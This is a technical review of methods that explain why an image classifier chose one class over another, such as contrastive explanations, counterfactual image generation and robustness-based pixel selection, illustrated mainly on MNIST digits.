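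They compare these pictures with two standard methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. LIME divides the image into segments and fits a simple model to estimate how much each segment matters. LRP marks parts of the strokes and leaves the background neutral, and LIME marks most of the digit, but neither marks the line that would make the 3 a 5.

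This comparison consists of example digits, with no score for how well each method did and no ratings from viewers. The only number that covers MNIST is a success rate of 100%, meaning that every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. CEM only accepts results that meet this condition, so the rate shows that the search works but not that the additions look like strokes, since an adversarial perturbation would also change the class.

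Experts did rate the explanations in another experiment, on 45 invoices that a network had sorted by fraud risk. They accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, for which there was no competing method. They also accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives, compared with 88.2% of LRP's explanations, a difference of about one invoice.

The contrast with LRP on digits may also be partly due to how the pixels are scaled. According to *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), LRP is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the pixel value in networks with ReLU activations, so it too gives blank pixels zero when black is coded as 0. In earlier work that scaled the images to an average of zero, LRP did mark blank pixels. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe the background as zero, but their supplement gives an input range of −0.5 to 0.5, so it is unclear what scale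 they used for the LRP maps.

*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) measured the effect of the autoencoder term. The study generated 1,500 altered digits with each of several versions of the objective, then reconstructed every digit with two further autoencoders, one trained only on the new class and one only on the original class. Dividing the first autoencoder's error by the second's gives a ratio below 1 if the altered digit looks more like the new class. The ratio averaged 1.56 without CEM's autoencoder term and 1.36 with it. One altered 5, which the network classified as a 3, still looked like a 5, and the general autoencoder reconstructed it as a clear 5. The term penalizes images that don't resemble digits, so an image that still looks like the original digit gets only a small penalty.

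They add a term that pulls the altered image towards a prototype of one particular class. The prototype is the average of five training examples from that class, each compressed by the autoencoder. Using this term instead of CEM's autoencoder term reduced the ratio to 1.16 and cut the average search time from 13 seconds to 3. Even then, the average result looked slightly more like the old digit than the new one.

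Photographs raise a different problem, because CEM needs a pixel value that means "nothing here". In a follow-up by much of the same team, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) therefore add named attributes, such as makeup or a fringe, to photographs of faces instead of brightening pixels. In two surveys with 200 participants in all, people found this version of CEM slightly more useful than LIME or GradCAM, mainly because of the pertinent negatives. However, the wording may account for some of this preference, because the pertinent negatives came with a description in words, while people had to interpret the other explanations by eye.

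### Letting the user name the class

CEM's condition on the scores compares y with whichever other class scores highest, so the user cannot choose the alternative. Dhurandhar and colleagues intend this, because they want to distinguish the input from the "closest" class. One of their invoices had medium risk and could have moved to either low or high. CEM found that high risk was closer, so it explained why the risk was medium rather than high. That explanation would not have helped someone who wanted to know why the risk was not low.

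Luss and colleagues keep the same condition. According to Seldon's documentation page *alibi.explainers.cem module*, the version of CEM in the open-source library Alibi has no setting for a target class either.

On paper the change is small. The condition for a named class t would be:

- f(δ) = max(highest score among all classes except t − score of t, −κ)

It covers every class, not only y, so that no third class can get the highest score. With t = 2, the four-pixel search would now return the lower-right gap.

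Artelt and Hammer define the problem as finding the smallest change that makes the classifier output a requested label. They treat a pertinent negative as an ordinary counterfactual, and their formula drops the rule that the change can only add ink. Another way to target a class is to use the prototype term, which Van Looveren and Klaise aim at the nearest class. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) notes that the user can choose the class instead, and *Semi-supervised counterfactual explanations* (2023) uses the nearest class only when no one has specified a class.

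*Counterfactual Explanation Based on Gradual Construction for Deep Networks* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2020) applied CEM to MNIST digits with a specified target class. The results were readable for 7 to 9, 4 to 9, 5 to 8, 1 to 5 and 1 to 7. For 8 to 3, 8 to 2, 7 to 3, 5 to 3 and 9 to 8, the network changed its answer but the image still looked like the original digit. These are selected examples, so they don't give a failure rate.

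Some of the failures would be expected if Jung and colleagues kept the rule against erasing, since adding ink to an 8 can't make a normal 3. But CEM also failed to turn a 9 into an 8, even though that takes only one more stroke, at the lower left. A search for the nearest class can avoid hard pairs like these, but a user may well ask about one.

To find the cause, Jung and colleagues compared the class scores of 100 failed images that the network now called 0 with those of 100 training images of 0. The failed images generally had higher scores for classes 1 to 9, so the search had raised the score of 0 without removing the evidence for other digits. Their method changes the image in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and pushes all ten scores towards their averages for real examples of the target class. It produced recognisable digits for the five pairs on which CEM had failed, and did best in a survey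 of 30 people who judged whether images from four methods looked like the intended digit. It can erase ink as well as add it, so its result is not a pertinent negative in CEM's sense.

### Ink that gets in the way

The presence of a stroke can also count against the target class. A year earlier, three members of the same group had worked on this problem in *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (Kang, Jung and Lee, 2019). They looked for "undesirable" pixels, meaning parts of a photograph that lower the probability of a class the user chooses. Their method learns a mask that blurs some regions to raise that probability, while blurring as little as possible.

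This simple version gave a different mask on each run. Kang and colleagues suspect that the softmax is the cause, because a class's probability can rise when its own score rises or when the other scores fall. They therefore split the search into two versions. The first penalises changes in the average score of the other classes, so the gain has to come mainly from the chosen class. The second penalises changes in the chosen class's score and lowers the probabilities of the other classes. In a photograph where the chosen class was "mobile home", the first version marked the windows and the second marked parts of a truck. Both gave consistent masks.

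One example is a targeted explanation in the sense used here, because Kang and colleagues asked why the network had not chosen African elephant. The network classified the photograph as a tusker, an elephant with long tusks, with a probability of 72.1%. When the mask blurred the ends of the tusks, African elephant became the top class at 72.3%.

They also tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Blurring less than 4% of the pixels closed, on average, 49% of the gap between the class's probability and 100% for one network, and 45% for another. However, the class in this test was always the one with the highest probability before the blurring. The figures therefore show that the method can raise the probability of a network's original answer. The evidence for questions about another class is limited to examples like the elephant.

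CEM looks for missing ink, while this method marks existing ink that favours the chosen class over the other. In the original four-pixel example, no ink in the 7 favours 7 over 9, so a search for undesirable pixels finds nothing useful. If the 7 has a crossbar, the search can mark it because it supports 7 and does nothing for 9. CEM cannot mark the crossbar because it never erases ink. Kang and colleagues say that pertinent negatives are useful only when the classes resemble each other. Dhurandhar and colleagues largely agree, and give the example of a microwave and an airplane, where so much is missing that listing it would overwhelm the user.

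### Networks that respond to absence

CEM shows that adding a stroke changes the class, but it doesn't show how the network represents the stroke's absence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this representation. By its definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. This requires only a negative connection from whatever detects the concept and another source of positive input to keep the unit active when the concept is missing.

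They demonstrate this with a small network that learned to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. Both kinds also contained red and blue pixels. For the "no green pixel" output, the network learned a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green. Integrated gradients, applied in the usual way to an image without green, marked the red and blue pixels, which don't distinguish the two classes. It could not mark a green pixel because the image had none.

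Hesse and colleagues keep the attribution method but apply it to different images. To find which absent features support a class, they compute the map for that class's score on images from other classes and look for negative regions. They call this non-target attribution. In the green-pixel experiment, the map for "no green pixel" now showed a strong negative value at the green pixel.

The same change works in the four-pixel classifier. A 9 has ink in the upper-left gap, so multiplying the pixel value there by its weight for the score of 7 gives −1. A 2 gives −1 at the lower-right gap. The user can therefore choose the target class by choosing the image, even with black as the reference value. But the map is computed from one particular image of the other digit, so on real handwriting it would show where that digit has its stroke, and the user would have to work out where the same stroke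 would go in the 7.

For networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues also searched for the photo patches that activated each channel (one feature map) least. They pasted these patches into the corners of the 100 images that activated the channel most. In VGG19, the average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches lowered it only to 2.68. The effect was statistically significant in all 512 final-layer channels they examined in VGG19 and in 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. These counts probably overstate how much networks rely on absence, because the researchers chose the patches for their low activation, which made some drop almost certain.

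Hesse and colleagues also tested whether suppression changes predictions. When they pasted in eight patches that suppressed the most important channel, ResNet-50's prediction changed on 84% of the images it had classified correctly, against 8% for random patches. But such patches can also contain evidence for another class, such as a different dog's snout. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the rate was 8.2%, against 3.5% for random patches. Suppression therefore has a real effect, but most of the 84% must have come from what the patches added.

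An experiment with photographs of skin lesions gives clearer evidence that a network can rely on the absence of a feature. In the training images, every benign lesion had a colourful sticker-like patch beside it and no malignant lesion did. Hesse and colleagues first applied a common remedy, which penalises the network during training if the map for the correct class marks the patch. They then tested the network on images with the patches reversed, so that only malignant lesions had them. It classified 17% of the malignant lesions correctly, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When they also penalised the network for marking the patch in the map for "malignant" on benign images, this figure rose to 43%, and overall accuracy on the reversed images rose from 41% to 59%.

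Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish a pertinent negative from a feature with negative relevance, because the first supports the predicted class and the second counts against it. Under Hesse and colleagues' definition, the two can be the same network connection, observed in different images. For example, a closed loop counts against 7 in an image of a 9, and its absence supports 7 in an image of a 7. Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative region alone does not prove that a concept's absence supports the class, since attribution maps are noisy, and they check some of their results by inserting the concept and measuring the drop. They did not test the method on digits.

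## Redrawing the digit as the target class

Turning a 7 into a 2 requires adding a foot at the bottom and may also require erasing part of the stem. A counterfactual image allows both kinds of change. Subtracting the original from it gives a difference map, which usually shows added ink in one colour and removed ink in another. The map serves as a targeted explanation: the digit is not in the target class because it lacks the added ink and contains the removed ink. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals* (2026) presents photographs this way, stacking the original, the changed version and the difference map vertically.

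### Why a free search produces noise

The simplest way to find a counterfactual is to adjust the pixels directly. An optimiser minimises a loss that falls as t becomes more likely, plus a penalty for distance from the original. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, tried this on an MNIST 9 with 7 as the target. Their classifier, a small network with a test accuracy above 90%, gave the altered image a very high probability of being a 7, although to a person it was almost indistinguishable from the original 9.

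A made-up example shows why this happens. Suppose a classifier scores an image of a 7 three points higher as a 7 than as a 9, and each of 392 blank pixels, half the image, would lower that lead by 0.1 if fully inked. A stroke of 20 fully inked pixels lowers the lead by 2, which is not enough to change the classification. A faint haze, with a tenth of full ink on all 392 pixels, lowers it by 3.92, which puts 9 ahead. The haze is also much closer to the original image, with a sum of squared changes of 3.92 against 20 for the stroke. An optimiser that minimises squared distance will therefore produce haze rather than a stroke.

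CEM's autoencoder term makes such results less likely but does not rule them out. Other methods restrict where the changed image can come from. They copy pieces of a real image of class t, search only among images a generative model can produce, or train a network on real digits to turn one class into another.

### Copying pieces of a real digit

Goyal and colleagues take the pieces from a second image, which they call the distractor. Their method works on the grid of features that the network's last convolutional layer produces:

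1. Choose a class t and a distractor that the network already assigns to t. On MNIST, Goyal and colleagues chose both at random.
2. Run both images through the convolutional layers. On MNIST this gives each image a grid of 4 by 4 cells, with 20 numbers in each cell.
3. Replace one cell of the original's grid with one cell of the distractor's, from any position, and run the rest of the network to get the probability of t. Do this for all 256 combinations.
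4. Keep the swap that raises the probability of t the most, and repeat until t scores higher than y.
5. Mark the region of the original that the replaced cell responds to, and the region of the distractor that the new cell came from.

The goal is to use as few swaps as possible, but finding the minimum would require testing combinations of swaps, and a 4 by 4 grid allows 28,800 combinations of two. Choosing the best swap one at a time takes at most 512 tests for two swaps, but it can miss a pair that works only together. The stopping rule also compares only t with y, so a third digit could in principle score higher than both.

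This avoids the haze because the search cannot adjust any number freely. Every cell holds values that the network computed from a real digit. Still, there may be no single image that would produce the mixed grid, and the network's response to it may then reveal little about how it treats real digits. Goyal and colleagues draw the edited digit by pasting the marked region of the distractor onto the original, but the change of class was found using the mixed grid, not this picture.

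On MNIST, with a network that classified 98.4% of the test images correctly, the method needed 2.67 swaps on average. In one example with target 4, the first swap puts the distractor's left-hand stroke where the original has only background, so the method can mark an empty region. In another, a 3 with target 5, the first swap replaces the upper curve with the horizontal stroke of a 5. Changing a 3 to a 5 can take several swaps, and one example uses three. The marks are coarse because there are only 16 cells.

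Goyal and colleagues checked the locations on artificial images with a single shape in one of nine squares, where the correct location is known, and the method found it every time. They measured class sensitivity on photographs of birds. When they changed the distractor but kept the target species, the first swap used the same cell of the original 78% of the time. When they changed the target species, this dropped to 42%. The map therefore depends more on which class the user asks about than on which example of that class the method uses. Some of the repeated choices in that 42% may be correct, since a bird's head can distinguish it from several other species.

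The two regions marked for a swap showed the same body part in only 20% of cases, and in one example the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that the search picks any swap that works, without evidence that the network recognised the distractor because of the copied piece. This leaves it unclear why the swap succeeds.

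A study tested whether the marks help people learn to tell bird species apart. In short sessions, 26 graduate students practised on two species and then classified new photographs from memory. They scored 78.8% when the feedback on their mistakes included the counterfactual marks, 74.3% when it included GradCAM maps, and 71.1% when they were told only that they were wrong. The advantage over GradCAM was significant only at a 51% confidence level, so it could easily be due to chance.

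### Searching the images a generator can draw

*CDeepEx*, by Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, uses a generative model and needs no distractor. This kind of network turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. After training on digits, it turns most codes into something like a digit, so a small change to the code tends to bend, lengthen or close a stroke. Feghahati and colleagues tried a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a variational autoencoder (VAE). A GAN learns to produce images by competing with a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. A VAE is an autoencoder that can also turn new codes into plausible images.

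The method first finds a code z0 whose image closely matches the original. The match is never exact, so the method stores the small leftover difference and adds it to every image it generates afterwards. The search then looks for the code closest to z0 that meets two conditions:

- the classifier considers y and t equally likely
- every other class is less likely than both, by at least a set amount

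The explanation is the difference between this image and the original, with red marking ink to add and blue marking ink to remove. The classifier scores y and t equally on this image, so the image is not quite a counterfactual.

The second condition is necessary because a third class can become more likely than both y and t. In the four-pixel classifier, filling the lower-right gap leaves the margin between 7 and 9 unchanged but makes 2 the predicted class, so a search that required only the tie could mark the foot of a 2 when the question was about 9. An earlier method, xGEMs, lacks the second condition. When Feghahati and colleagues ran their own version of it on MNIST, a third class typically overtook both y and t, and parts of that third digit often appeared in the map.

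They also compared CDeepEx with LIME, GradCAM, LRP and prediction difference analysis, which measures how the output changes when parts of the image are replaced. To get a contrastive map from GradCAM, LIME and LRP, they subtracted the map for t from the map for y, using 400 different weights for t. They then averaged the results that lowered the probability of y and raised that of t when applied to the image. The classifier had a test accuracy of 99%, and the target was always its second choice:

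| Question | What CDeepEx marked | Feghahati and colleagues' verdict on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Why 4 and not 9? | The gap at the top is open | No specific verdict |
| Why 0 and not 6? | The circle is too thick and the line at the top too short | None gave a meaningful answer |
| Why 5 and not 6? | The lower gap is open | LIME marked the gap, but also much else |
| Why 3 and not 8? | The strokes that would complete an 8 are missing | None was correct |

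These judgments are based on one example of each pair, with no score or outside judges. Other examples cover more distant targets, such as a 2 compared with 0, 3 and 7. In those examples, the GAN version gave visually similar maps for most digits from three different starting codes, which matters because the search can reach different answers.

*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) produces many variations of the digit instead of a single counterfactual. It encodes the digit with a VAE, adds small random amounts to the code, and decodes the results. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output for each variation from its pixels, and the linear model's weights form the map. In the paper's example, the classifier ranks an image of a 5 as most likely a 5, then a 9, then an 8. The map for 9 shows that closing the top loop would make the classifier more confident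 in a 9. (The caption calls this class 6, presumably by mistake, since a 5 becomes a 6 when its lower loop closes.) The map explains only the output for 9, not the difference between the outputs for 9 and 5. Whole strokes also appear or disappear at once in the variations, so a linear model can't easily separate the pixels of a stroke that matter from those that don't.

### Learning a path from one class to another

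CDeepEx runs a new search for every question. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, October 2026) instead trains one network that can redraw any digit as any other. It uses flow matching, in which a network learns the direction in which an image should change at each point on a path.

In each round of training, CounterFlow picks a source class and a target class, say 7 and 9, and draws a batch of images that the classifier assigns to each. It pairs every 7 with the 9 in the batch that has the most similar VAE code, then blends each pair, for example 30% of the way from the 7 to the 9. The network receives the blend, its position along the path and both class labels, and learns to predict the pixel-by-pixel difference between the 9 and the 7. A second loss term penalises the network if the classifier doesn't classify the blend as a 9 after a small step in the predicted direction.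 This penalty grows towards the end of the path.

The user supplies the digit and t, and the classifier supplies y. CounterFlow then changes the digit in 40 small steps. It avoids noise because it has learned to imitate differences between real digits. It needs the class labels to reach the target class reliably. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, 100% of the results reached the target class with the labels and 8.6% without them.

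Sevellec and colleagues compared CounterFlow on MNIST with two earlier methods. C3LT, from 2022, learns a separate set of transformations for each pair of classes, so ten digits require 45 sets. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), like CounterFlow, uses flow matching, but it moves the digit's VAE code back towards random noise under the old class and then forward under the new one, repeating this as often as necessary. All three methods explained the same classifier, which had a test accuracy of 99.9%.

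CounterFlow had the highest success rate, with the classifier assigning 99.6% of its digits to the requested class. Sevellec and colleagues measured realism and closeness with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of a network's features across two sets of images. A lower value means the sets are more alike. CounterFlow's digits scored 105.7 against real digits of the target class, the best of the three methods, and 3,224.5 against digits of the source class. LeapFactual's digits stayed closer to the source class but were the least realistic, and C3LT did worst overall. Pairing the training digits at random instead of by similarity lowered CounterFlow's success rate only slightly, to 99.4%, but raised the two distances to 112.0 and 3,634.2.

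Both distances are imperfect measures of a targeted explanation. The closeness distance compares the new digits with the source class as a whole, rather than with the digits they were redrawn from. If CounterFlow redrew a 7 as a 9 in someone else's handwriting, the score might hardly change, but the difference map would be full of irrelevant strokes. The examples keep the writer's slant and stroke thickness, which suggests that this problem is uncommon. The realism distance uses features from the classifier being explained, because the usual network for this measure was trained on photographs. A change that misleads the classifier could therefore also improve the realism score.

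### How much of the picture comes from the generator

A generative model learns what digits look like independently of the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that its counterfactuals may therefore look plausible without describing the classifier. Kelly and colleagues call this using one black box to explain another. In the experiment that turned a 9 into a 7, Altmeyer and colleagues also searched the codes of a VAE, and the result looked much more like a 7. The classifier was very confident that both versions were 7s, so its confidence could not show which one better reflected what it had learned.

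Sevellec and colleagues followed several digits along CounterFlow's path and found that the class usually changed early. They say most of the path "makes the class change plausible rather than induces it". A map of the difference between the first and last images will therefore include a lot of ink that was not needed to change the class. One could instead subtract the original from the first image on the path that the classifier assigns to t, although that image would look less like a finished digit. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* calls the lack of any limit on where changes can occur a "fundamental flaw" of visual counterfactuals. With such a limit, the user could redraw only the upper-left gap of a 7 and see whether that is enough for the classifier to call it a 9.

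Kelly and colleagues used a GAN-based method to turn brain scans and skin lesion photographs that a classifier labelled healthy into ones it labelled diseased. The results were much more alike than the originals, which suggests that the GAN had learned to turn every image into nearly the same picture. Kelly and colleagues add that a classifier relying on a simple shortcut may have made this worse.

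Feghahati and colleagues tested the objection on MNIST. They trained a classifier without any 8s, then gradually added some, saving versions that recognised 0%, 30%, 60% and 99% of 8s. They used the same generator each time to produce maps explaining why each version did not classify a digit as an 8. The maps came closer to showing the strokes of a real 8 as the classifier improved. If the maps depended only on the generator, they should have been equally good every time.

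In another test, every 8 in the training data had a small grey square at the top left. The resulting classifier recognised only 5% of normal 8s, and called 77% of other digits an 8 when they had the square. To explain why a digit was not classified as an 8, CDeepEx marked the missing square, while prediction difference analysis, LIME and GradCAM did not. This is good evidence that the classifier can determine what appears in the map. But CDeepEx can reveal the classifier's reliance on the square only if the generator can draw it. A generator trained only on ordinary digits would probably draw the missing strokes of an 8 instead.

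Feghahati and colleagues point out that a change that looks wrong to a person is more informative than one that looks right. A change that looks wrong exposes a problem with the classifier. If the change looks right, the classifier may still have other faults, because the method shows only one of many changes that could have the same effect. So a neatly closed loop in answer to "why not a 9?" is much weaker evidence of a sound classifier than a grey square in answer to "why not an 8?" is of a faulty one.

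Sevellec and colleagues also changed the classifier, but with a different aim. On CIFAR-10, they switched off a preprocessing step, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%. CounterFlow still reached the target class every time, and both distances stayed within two points of their earlier values. The researchers take this as a sign that the method does not need an accurate classifier. It could equally mean that the pictures depend little on the classifier they are supposed to explain, though averages over thousands of images can't show whether individual pictures changed. Using a classifier trained to resist adversarial perturbations had a larger effect. The success rate fell to 83.5%, and the results looked more like real images of the target class.

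Another response, from Altmeyer and colleagues, is to drop the generator and produce images with the classifier itself. They start from random pixels and repeatedly adjust them to raise the score of t, adding a little noise at each step. They call a counterfactual faithful if it resembles these images, and their search favours changes that raise the score of t and leave the classifier with little uncertainty. The result should look realistic only if the classifier has learned what a realistic t looks like.

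Kelly and colleagues start with a healthy scan and find the most similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased. They identify a small set of pixels in the diseased scan that is enough to produce that label, then gradually move the pixels in one region of the healthy scan towards the values in this set until the class changes. On brain scans, this worked in 85% of cases and kept the image closer to the original than the generative methods did. The edit need not look like a tumour, and they argue that an auditor wants to see unrealistic edits that change the class. On MNIST, the method would do little to prevent meaningless patches, because almost every digit contains the full range of values from black to white.

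*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes measuring how many of the counterfactuals that change the original classifier's answer also change a retrained classifier's answer. This check works with or without a generator. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, build a similar requirement into the search by looking for images that many plausible versions of the classifier confidently assign to t. Both approaches help filter out adversarial perturbations that depend on the details of one network. But a user may want to know about those details, and a generator that always drew a perfect 9 would pass the check with any competent classifier.

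A more direct test is to make the marked change by hand. Feghahati and colleagues did this for a network that sorted photographs of faces by sex and hair colour. CDeepEx had marked the eyes as the reason the network did not classify a dark-haired woman as blonde, so they brightened her eyes and left the rest of the photograph alone. The probability of "blonde" rose, as expected from the map. They conclude that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour. But the probability of "dark-haired" stayed above 0.9 throughout, so brightening the eyes was far from enough to change the answer.

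## Finding the pixels where the smallest change reaches the target class

Feghahati and colleagues tested a region of the image, a woman's eyes, by brightening it and checking how the classifier reacted. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues use a similar test to choose the region. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, they measure the smallest change to a given set of pixels that changes the predicted class, then look for the pixels where a very small change is enough. If the user names a target class, the change has to produce that class. They describe the resulting targeted explanation as an answer to "Why is this example classified as y instead of t".

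These changes are adversarial perturbations, which the methods in the last two sections were designed to avoid. Here the user sees only a map of the pixels the perturbation could change, so any faint haze it would add doesn't appear in the picture. The haze can still affect which pixels the method picks.

### Distance through a set of pixels

Let S be a set of pixels and δ a change to the image x. The method is built on this quantity:

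- distance(S) = the smallest size of δ such that the classifier no longer assigns x + δ to y, where δ is zero at every pixel outside S

For images, Hsieh and colleagues measure size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If black is 0 and white is 1, fully inking one blank pixel is a change of size 1, and fully inking four is a change of size 2. The targeted version replaces one condition:

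- distance(S, t) = the smallest size of δ such that the classifier assigns x + δ to t, where δ is zero at every pixel outside S

To meet this condition, t must score higher than all nine other digits, not only y. The distance to t is never shorter than the untargeted distance, because any change that makes the classifier predict t also stops it from predicting y.

For the four-pixel 7, the distance to 9 through the upper-left gap, a, is 1/3, the change at which the two classes tie. Changing the lower-right gap, c, cannot reach 9, because ink there lowers the scores of 7 and 9 equally.

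| Pixels free to change | Distance to any other class | Distance to 9 | Distance to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (upper-left gap) | 1/3 | 1/3 | Unreachable |
| c (lower-right gap) | 1/2 | Unreachable | 1/2 |
| b and d (top bar and diagonal) | Unreachable | Unreachable | Unreachable |
| All four | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The distances identify the correct gap for each target without a reference value to represent an absent feature, because every change starts from the pixel's current value. A blank pixel can therefore matter as much as an inked one.

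### Grading a marked region

A map divides the image into marked and unmarked pixels, and Hsieh and colleagues grade it with two distances. The marked distance is the smallest change to the marked pixels alone that reaches the target class, and the unmarked distance is the smallest such change to the unmarked pixels alone. A good map has a short marked distance and a long unmarked distance.

Suppose the map for "why not a 9?" marks the upper-left gap. The marked distance is 1/3, and the unmarked distance is infinite because no change to the other three pixels produces a 9. This is the best result a map can get. A map that marks the top bar instead gets the worst, with an infinite marked distance and an unmarked distance of 1/3.

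When the question has no target, a map can score best on one grade but not on the other. Marking only the upper-left gap still gives the shortest possible marked distance, 1/3, but the unmarked distance is only 1/2 because changing the other gap still produces a 2. The unmarked distance becomes infinite only if the map marks both gaps. This is because one easy way of reaching another class is enough to make the marked distance short, but the map must cover every easy way to make the unmarked distance long.

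An untargeted map may therefore mix the reasons against several classes. Hsieh and colleagues show such a map for a 7 and say the digit might become a 4 or a 0 if the marked pixels were white. In another example, extra ink to the left of a 1 could make it a 4 or a 7. Naming a target removes this mixture in principle, because changes that lead to other classes no longer count.

To grade methods that rank pixels, Hsieh and colleagues mark the top 5% of pixels, then the top 10%, and so on up to 45%. They plot each distance against the size of the marked set and report the area under the curve.

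### Estimating the distance

Finding these distances exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every network. Hsieh and colleagues estimate them with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to search for adversarial perturbations. At each step, PGD uses the gradient to change only the pixels in S, in a direction that favours the target class t, or another class if there is no target. If the total change exceeds a set limit, PGD scales it back.

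Hsieh and colleagues run 100 steps of PGD for each limit. If the class changes, they try a smaller limit, and if it doesn't, they try a larger one. This binary search narrows down the smallest limit at which PGD succeeds.

The distance PGD finds is an upper bound on the true distance. If PGD finds that a = 0.4 turns the four-pixel 7 into a 9, the distance to 9 is at most 0.4, because that change produces an image classified as a 9. The true distance here is 1/3. If PGD finds no change that works, one may still exist, because PGD follows the gradient and can miss it. Overestimates make the marked distance look worse than it is and the unmarked distance look better, so a map can seem to cover every way to reach another class when PGD merely failed to find one.

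This kind of estimate can be accurate on small networks. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compared a pool of seven attacks, including PGD, with an exact solver on about 2,200 MNIST digits. The pool's distances were about 4% too long on average. They rose almost in proportion to the true distances, which matters more for ranking regions than the size of the error.

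Those networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and the attacks could change the whole image to reach any other class. The size of a change was measured by its largest effect on any one pixel. Greedy-AS, the method that Hsieh and colleagues build on these distances, relies on PGD alone and often restricts it to part of the image. Errors may be larger in that setting, because *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that PGD with a single random start found adversarial perturbations on MNIST less often as the true distance grew. Allowing fewer pixels to change or naming a target can lengthen the distance but not shorten it, so the estimates may be least reliable for a target that looks nothing like the original digit.

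*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) shows that a search can fail to change an image's class even when a small enough change exists. With every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, PGD ran for 200 steps from each of ten random starts and could not change the class of an 8. An exact solver found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a 2.

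Verification methods give lower bounds on the distance. Hsieh and colleagues decided against using them because they are slow to compute and often loose. They cite *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), which compared verified lower bounds with upper bounds from PGD on ten MNIST digits. For networks that weren't specially trained to be easier to verify, the lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds. The true distance lies between them, so part of the gap could come from PGD overestimating it.

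### Choosing the pixels

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it is impossible to try every possible region. The obvious shortcut is a greedy search, which starts with no marked pixels, tests each pixel in turn, marks the one that improves the chosen grade most, and repeats.

This search works badly when pixels matter only in combination. Changing a single pixel can rarely turn one digit into another, so at the start the marked distance is infinite for almost every choice, and the search has little basis for choosing between pixels. The four-pixel classifier shows the problem on a small scale if the 7 has a crossbar, the fifth pixel that adds 0.5 to the score of 7. Erasing the crossbar alone cannot produce a 9, and filling the upper-left gap alone requires a change of 0.5. Allowing both to change shortens the distance slightly, to 0.49, but a search that tests the crossbar by itself would find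 no benefit from including it.

Greedy-AS, short for "greedy by set aggregation score", tests pixels in groups instead:

1. Start with an empty marked set S.
2. Draw 5,000 random subsets of the pixels that are not yet in S.
3. For each subset A, use PGD to estimate the distance that would result if the map marked both S and A.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts this distance from which pixels are in A. Each pixel's coefficient estimates how much marking it changes the distance.
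5. Add the best 5% of pixels to S, about 39 on MNIST, and go back to step 2 until S is large enough.

The most negative coefficients are best for a short marked distance, and the most positive are best for a long unmarked distance. The only difference for a targeted map is that PGD has to reach the target class t. Four rounds mark 20% of the image, the amount shown in most of the digit examples.

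In the first round, the coefficients estimate Banzhaf values, which come from the mathematics of voting. A pixel's Banzhaf value is the average change in distance from adding that pixel to a group of other pixels, taken over every possible group. The better-known Shapley value also averages over groups, but gives groups of different sizes different weights.

In the four-pixel example, suppose we record a distance of 1 whenever the class is unreachable. With 9 as the target, adding the upper-left gap to the marked set always cuts the marked distance from 1 to 1/3, so its Banzhaf value is −2/3. The other pixels have no effect and get 0. With no target, adding the lower-right gap also lowers the distance, but only in sets without the upper-left gap. The values are −0.42 for the upper-left gap and −0.25 for the lower-right gap, so both appear in the map.

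Hsieh and colleagues cite a 1992 proof by Hammer and Holzman that the regression gives exact Banzhaf values if it includes every subset. According to *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024), that proof applies only when the result is 0 or 1 and adding a member to a group never lowers it. A distance doesn't meet these conditions, but Liu and colleagues prove the same equality for results of any kind, so the approach is sound in theory.

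Using 5,000 subsets for 784 pixels gives about six per pixel, while Liu and colleagues used 20 per feature in their main comparison of methods. Their error bound also loosens as the result differs more from a simple sum of separate contributions. Distances can differ from such a sum a lot, because once there is one easy way to reach the target, adding another changes the distance little. The coefficients are therefore probably fairly noisy, though averaging over groups should still work much better than testing pixels one at a time.

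Random groups of pixels also bring back the haze. If every subset is equally likely, a typical one contains about half of the available pixels, nearly 400 in the first round. The smallest change that reaches another class is then probably a faint one spread over many pixels. A pixel can get a good coefficient by contributing to such a change, even if no person would draw a stroke there.

### Different targets for the same digit

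Hsieh and colleagues' main example is the 7 from the start of this report. When the target is 9, the map marks the upper left of the digit, where ink would close the loop. When the target is 2, it marks the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would form the foot. Both regions are blank in the original image. The slides for the paper show four digits with two targets each, and Hsieh and colleagues describe the changes between targets as meaningful.

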